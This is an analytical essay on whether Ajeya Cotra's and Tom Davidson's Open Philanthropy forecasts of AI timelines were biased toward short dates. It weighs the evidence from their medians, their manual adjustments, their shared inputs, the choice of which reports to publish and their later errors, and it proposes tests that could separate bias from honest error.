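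A late median limits how far the inputs can have drifted, but it can't show that they didn't drift. How much it does show depends on when Cotra privately expected AI, which outsiders don't know. If she expected it in the 2030s, her result modestly raises the odds that the inputs didn't drift, perhaps by a factor of 1.5 or 2. If she already expected it around 2050, drift toward that date would have produced the result she published.

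The direction of her largest manual adjustment is better evidence. She estimated that reducing the probability of cheap training runs moved her dates five to ten years later. Without that change, her median would have been somewhere in the 2040s, which still isn't short, but the adjustment moved her forecast away from the early dates that a bias toward short timelines would favor.

Davidson also lowered his estimate substantially by rejecting the result of Laplace's rule, a standard method that had given him 20%, twice Karnofsky's minimum. A reader of his forum post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* asked whether 20% was too high, noting that the researchers at Dartmouth had been very optimistic and that, if one rules out AGI until 2028, Laplace's rule gives about 10% by 2036, close to Davidson's own answer. Davidson replied that his own estimate would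 drop to about 4% on the same assumption. He accepted the researchers' optimism as a reason for a somewhat higher first-trial probability, but not for one as high as 50%. Someone who wanted a high number would probably have accepted the reader's defense of 20%.

But an example in his reply makes it harder to judge whether rejecting Laplace's rule raised or lowered his forecast. If one starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, Laplace's rule pushes that chance above 90% by 2020 and leaves less than a 2% chance of AGI by 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/100 instead, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%. Rejecting Laplace's rule therefore lowers the forecast if AGI is certainly possible, but raises it if there is a fair chance that AGI is impossible. Davidson's final model did include that chance, so a critic could say that he dropped a rule that would have made AGI by 2036 very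 unlikely.

That criticism seems strained, since he rejected the rule for what it implied about the 1950s and gave his reasons at length. But it shows that the direction of a single choice is weak evidence of motive.

### A community's usual answer

The accusation about community is that Cotra and Davidson worked among people who already expected AI fairly soon, and that this shaped their questions and methods. In 2024 Convergence Analysis reported that many prominent people in AI safety thought some transformative form of AI was more likely than not within four decades, and usually gave it a 10 to 50% chance within 15 years.

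Cotra's forecast fits this description closely, with a 50% chance within about 30 years and 18% within 16. She would have produced roughly this forecast if she had simply absorbed the views around her. But the comparison is partly circular, because Convergence Analysis used Cotra and Karnofsky as its examples, and by 2024 many of the others had read her report. Davidson's forecast doesn't fit at all. He worked at the same institution, but he gave a chance below 10% for the next 15 years and a median much more than four decades away.

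Karnofsky gives the best account of how Open Philanthropy came to ask these questions. He and some colleagues suspected this might be the most important century in history, mainly because of AI. In his 2021 summary, he said they had picked up the arguments mostly, perhaps entirely, from other people. They thought the key factual points would probably prove correct. When they took the idea to AI researchers and economists, they couldn't state it precisely enough for anyone to refute. So they made the arguments specific in technical reports, published the reports and paid outside experts to look for fatal flaws. Karnofsky wrote that the hypothesis had survived and that he believed it more strongly than before.

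This openly admits that the belief came before the models, but it also describes a reasonable way to test a belief. People usually investigate hypotheses they already find plausible, and nobody who expects AI in 2500 would spend more than a year modelling its arrival. The test could still have been too easy, because the hypothesis survived both a median of 2050 and a median after 2100. Karnofsky didn't say in that account what result from the reports would have made him give it up.

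He did say that a sceptic might suspect smart people of telling themselves a story about their place in history, "with lots of charts and numbers to rationalize it". He agreed that the discussion was too small, homogeneous and insular. But he thought it was better to risk some self-delusion than to ignore something this important until a field of experts had formed.

### A method that always gives a few per cent

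Some critics care less about the people than about the method, which they think will produce a noticeable probability almost regardless of the facts. One can test this by applying Davidson's method to earlier years. With his central first-trial probability of 1/300 and one trial per calendar year, the chance of AGI in the next 16 years is:

| Asked at the end of | Chance within 16 years |
|---|---|
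| 1956 | 5.1% |
| 1970 | 4.9% |
| 1990 | 4.6% |
| 2020 | 4.2% |

This version's answer hardly changes over 64 years, so the 4% it gives in 2020 is almost no evidence about the AI of that year. The critics are right about that part of the forecast. The remaining four points or so come from the growth of research and computing power, which is a fact about the field.

This doesn't make the 4% wrong. The same inputs gave AGI only an 18% chance of arriving by 2020, so its absence was no surprise. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to each of several successive periods and sees nothing happen hasn't made an obvious mistake. But both the critics and Davidson would expect the method to give a few per cent, so that result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and can't help decide between them.

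In 2016 Karnofsky himself rejected a crude form of this reasoning, writing that one shouldn't give something a substantial probability merely because people can't confidently recognise very low ones. He thought his own 10% was different because Open Philanthropy had investigated the question in ways that could have produced a lower number. He would have thought about the question quite differently if, for instance, expert surveys had put the date for a 10% chance much later, or if computers had clearly been decades away from matching the brain's processing power.

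Davidson's report is closer to the reasoning that Karnofsky rejected, because ignorance is much of the reason its probability isn't lower. But it differs in that Davidson used past technologies and mathematical conjectures to choose his inputs, and the least favourable set of inputs gave a probability of 1%.

### What the numbers were for

A modest forecast is weaker evidence of innocence if a modest forecast was all that anyone needed. Karnofsky's essays suggest that it was.

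In an essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky tried to explain why people find forecasts of transformative AI this century too wild to believe. He thought they usually rely on some simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder who says her start-up will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from the vast majority that won't be. Similarly, if humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in all, so the starting chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

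He thought the higher end was more reasonable, partly because technology has advanced so quickly in recent centuries. That still left his own estimate of 15 to 30% more than a hundred times too high, so he accepted that he had something to prove. His estimate came from three probabilities:

- a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100;
- if it arrives, at least a 50% chance that humans soon stop being the main force in world events;
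- if that happens, at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can create a stable civilisation across the galaxy.

Multiplying the first two gives about 33%, and multiplying all three gives about 17%.

Replacing the two-thirds with Davidson's sceptical-looking 20% by 2100 gives results of 10% and 5%. These are less than a third as large, but still at least 50 times the starting chance of 1 in 1,000. Someone who accepted Karnofsky's other two numbers would have reached much the same practical conclusion from Davidson's report as from Cotra's.

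Karnofsky wrote that Davidson's probabilities were lower than his own "but not much lower", and concluded that more detailed evidence about AI didn't have to overcome an enormous burden of proof.

Karnofsky's essay on bounding timelines treats Cotra's report similarly. Cotra left out factors that would almost certainly matter, whereas climate modellers include every major factor they know of and try to predict the temperature. Karnofsky also thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI the way she modelled, through sheer trial and error on very long tasks. He expected many narrower systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general. He therefore used her report to decide which probabilities were defensible, and he could sympathise with putting the chance of transformative AI by 2100 anywhere from one in three to 80 or 90%. He mainly wanted to know how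 seriously to take the idea that this could be the most important century, and any probability in that range would have been reason enough to take it seriously.

In the debate at the time, a modest forecast could also support the case for preparing for advanced AI. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), recalls Helen Toner's observation that the vocabulary has changed. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines expected advanced AI in roughly 10 to 20 years and thought it was time to start preparing. People with "long" timelines saw no sign that it would arrive in the next 30 years and thought work on controlling it was premature. Cotra's median was 30 years away, and she gave an 18% chance of transformative AI within 16 years. That was enough to reject the view that preparation was premature, even though her median wasn't short.

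Ord makes the same point about decisions today with the example of a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. An eruption is unlikely, but the mayor still can't ignore the risk. Ord thinks governments should do more to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging against an early date and begun to bet on one. A median of 2050 doesn't answer a sceptic whose main objection is that too much money goes to scenarios in which AI arrives soon.

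The numbers were useful to Open Philanthropy, but that doesn't show that anyone chose them for that reason. If a median of 2050 justified the grants as well as one of 2035 would, Cotra's employer had little to gain from the earlier date, which would also have been harder to defend. Any pressure would have been against very low probabilities, such as 1% by 2036. Even then the stakes were limited, because Karnofsky would probably have kept AI risk as a focus area anyway.

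### Moderation as a way to persuade

A more suspicious critic might say that the modesty was deliberate, because a forecast of 2050 sounds more responsible than one of 2030 and can persuade people who would dismiss the earlier date. One participant in the debate over Cotra's report valued the report for roughly this reason. He thought it could persuade well-read people who expected AGI in 2100 or later to expect it sooner.

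Karnofsky did make his published numbers more cautious. He said he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI didn't arrive by 2060, which on most topics would mean he gave it a 60 to 65% chance. Because of the burden of proof, he lowered the figure to 50%. He also thought Cotra's forecast was more likely to be too late than too early, but he kept his dates close to hers because he preferred to err on the conservative side.

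If his chance for 2036 was about 10% and his unshaded chance for 2060 was 60 to 65%, a straight line between them reaches 50% in the mid-2050s. The shading therefore moved his median by about five years, far too little to have hidden a short timeline. He also told his readers about the shading, which makes it unlikely that he meant to deceive them.

If some people who want short timelines deliberately publish later dates, a biased builder is more likely to produce a result like Cotra's. Raising that probability from 8% to 24% in the illustrative numbers reduces the likelihood ratio from 5 to about 1.7, so her result still favours honesty, but only weakly. It would count against her only if a strategic builder were more likely than an honest researcher to get a median near 2050.

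If the critic takes an early date as evidence of bias and a late date as evidence of cunning, no date could count against the charge. The critic therefore needs separate evidence of an attempt to persuade, and Cotra's behaviour points the other way. She left her report as a draft and asked readers not to share its main graphs on social media. That would be a poor way to persuade the public, although she could still have persuaded her colleagues and grantees.

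### A forecast that leaves out the author's view

Davidson's 8% is weak evidence about his leanings because he offered it only as a prior, not as his overall forecast.

An author who privately expected AGI quite soon could therefore have honestly published the same 8% prior. Suppose he thought the state of AI in 2021 was ten times as likely if AGI would arrive by 2036 as if it wouldn't. Starting from 8%, or odds of about 0.087 to 1, he would arrive at odds of 0.87 to 1, a 47% chance. A sceptic who accepted the same prior but thought the evidence was ten times as likely if AGI wouldn't arrive by then would end up below 1%.

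People who cite Davidson's figure to show that Open Philanthropy's staff were sceptical about AGI are misusing it, because it reflects the inputs he was willing to accept and is very weak evidence of when he expected AGI.

### Two reports from one institution

The two reports would count as separate pieces of evidence only if they were independent. In that case, if each were five times as likely to come from an honest author as from a biased one, together they would favour honesty by 5 × 5 = 25 to 1.

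Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts aren't independent. Davidson thanked Nick Beckstead for prompting and guiding his investigation, and Cotra, Karnofsky, Carlsmith, Muehlhauser and Roodman for comments. He also took his forecasts of computing prices and spending from Cotra's draft. Any pressure that affected one author could have affected the other, and a mistake about computing prices or spending could have affected both forecasts.

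The shared forecasts affected only part of Davidson's answer. His central figure was 15% when he counted computation, 8% when he counted researchers and 4% when he counted calendar years. The last two average 6%, so if Cotra's forecasts leaned too early, they would have added at most about two percentage points to his overall 8%. It is harder to adjust for Davidson and Cotra having the same employer. Since Davidson's figure was also low by design, his report should add little to what one concludes from Cotra's. If it multiplies the ratio by 1.2, the combined ratio is 6 rather than 25.

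There may also have been unpublished reports. An organisation that commissioned four models built in good faith, and got medians of 2035, 2050, 2070 and 2110, could mislead people just by choosing which to publish. To support short timelines, it would publish the model that gave 2035 and withhold the one that gave 2110.

In 2020 and 2021, Open Philanthropy appears to have favoured longer timelines in what it published. It released Davidson's report, which had a median after 2100, and didn't release its model with an earlier median until 2023. It could have withheld other reports, but those would support the charge of bias only if they were more sceptical of short timelines than Davidson's.

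A more important gap is that the evidence behind Karnofsky's 10% forecast in 2016 was unpublished. When he gave that number, his technical advisers hadn't decided whether to release the list of open problems it relied on. Cotra's and Davidson's reports can't fill that gap, because they address different questions from his.

### What the late dates reveal

Cotra's forecast now looks too late, and Astral Codex Ten said in 2026 that a timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Her defenders could take this as the best evidence that she wasn't biased toward short timelines, because such a bias should have made her forecast too early.

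But a forecast's error combines the effects of everything that went into it. Suppose a forecaster's hopes pull her date 10 years earlier and an honest mistake about algorithms pushes it 20 years later. Her forecast will be 10 years too late even though she is biased toward early dates. Cotra did make a similar mistake, as most of her error up to 2025 came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Outsiders can't remove the effect of that mistake to see whether any bias remains.

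The errors don't prove the opposite motive either. A researcher afraid of sounding extreme might have chosen a slow rate of algorithmic progress, but so might one who had spent little time on the subject, as Cotra said she had. Superforecasters outside the organisation had no obvious reason to protect its reputation, and they made larger errors in the same direction about the cost of training.

### A biased forecast can be right

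Whether Cotra and Davidson were biased is a separate question from whether their forecasts were good, because a biased process can produce a correct number. In 2020, someone might have picked 2032 because all their friends did, and they may turn out to be right while a careful person who picked 2050 turns out to be wrong.

Bias affects how much a reader should learn from the number alone. If Cotra would have published 2050 whatever her research had shown, readers learn from that date only what she already thought. But she also published her reasoning, so anyone could examine her estimate of the brain's computation, disagree with her forecast of spending and put different values into the spreadsheet. The strength of her arguments does not depend on whether she was biased.

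Showing that Cotra and Davidson were impartial also wouldn't vindicate their models, because there are other limits on what the forecasts can tell us. Karnofsky thought Cotra was modelling a way of building AI that developers almost certainly wouldn't follow. Davidson's model treated 2020 almost the same as 1970 until he added growth in research and computing.

People on both sides tend to confuse whether the forecasters were sincere with whether their forecasts are accurate. Critics who find a motive may feel free to ignore the model itself, and defenders who show that the forecasters were sincere may treat this as support for the forecast. The modest medians are slight evidence of sincerity, but the useful evidence about accuracy is the actual growth in computation and progress in algorithms and AI abilities.

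### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The best evidence would be a record of what the forecasters believed before they started, such as an email or a dated private document. If Cotra had written down a median of 2035 in 2019 and then published 2050, her published median would be 15 years later than the view she was supposedly confirming, which would be far stronger evidence against bias than the 2050 median alone. If she had written down 2050, drift would still be possible. If she had written down 2070, the critics' charge would merit further investigation, though new information could also have changed her mind.

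Karnofsky's 2016 post is the nearest thing to such a record, and it includes some of the findings that would have lowered his estimate. But it is limited as a test because he gave only a minimum, so nobody can tell whether later work moved his best guess up or down. He also doesn't seem to have reported later whether the list of open problems had grown.

Fixing the inputs in advance would also help. Medical researchers often register how they will analyse a trial before they see the results, so that they can't choose the analysis that gives the answer they want. Cotra could have committed to a rate of algorithmic progress and a set of weights before she calculated any dates. Davidson instead adjusted his inputs and results to fit each other. Philosophers often work this way, and he was open about it, but it means the 8% isn't a clean test of whether he wanted a number near 8%.

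Old drafts could show how the results changed, and a few figures from them survive. The version of Davidson's report that went to the academic reviewers had a central estimate of about 7% and a range of 1 to 17%, and the published version had 8% and 1 to 18%. Cotra's median moved by about a year between versions, from 2052 to 2053. Those changes are too small to suggest that anyone was steering the results at a late stage. But they don't cover the earlier months, when Davidson and Cotra were choosing the structure of their models and the results could most easily have drifted. The revision history of Cotra's spreadsheet would be more informative, especially if it recorded the date the model gave each time she changed an input.

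Outsiders could also test for bias without access to private files. The reader who preferred Laplace's rule suggested applying Davidson's framework to other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medical progress fast enough to keep people alive indefinitely, and Davidson agreed that this could be done. Researchers with no stake in AI could choose the inputs for these technologies and for AGI, using descriptions of each field's age and size with the names removed. A result for AGI much lower than 8% would suggest that Davidson had treated it generously, while a result close to 8% would mean that critics had to object to the framework itself.
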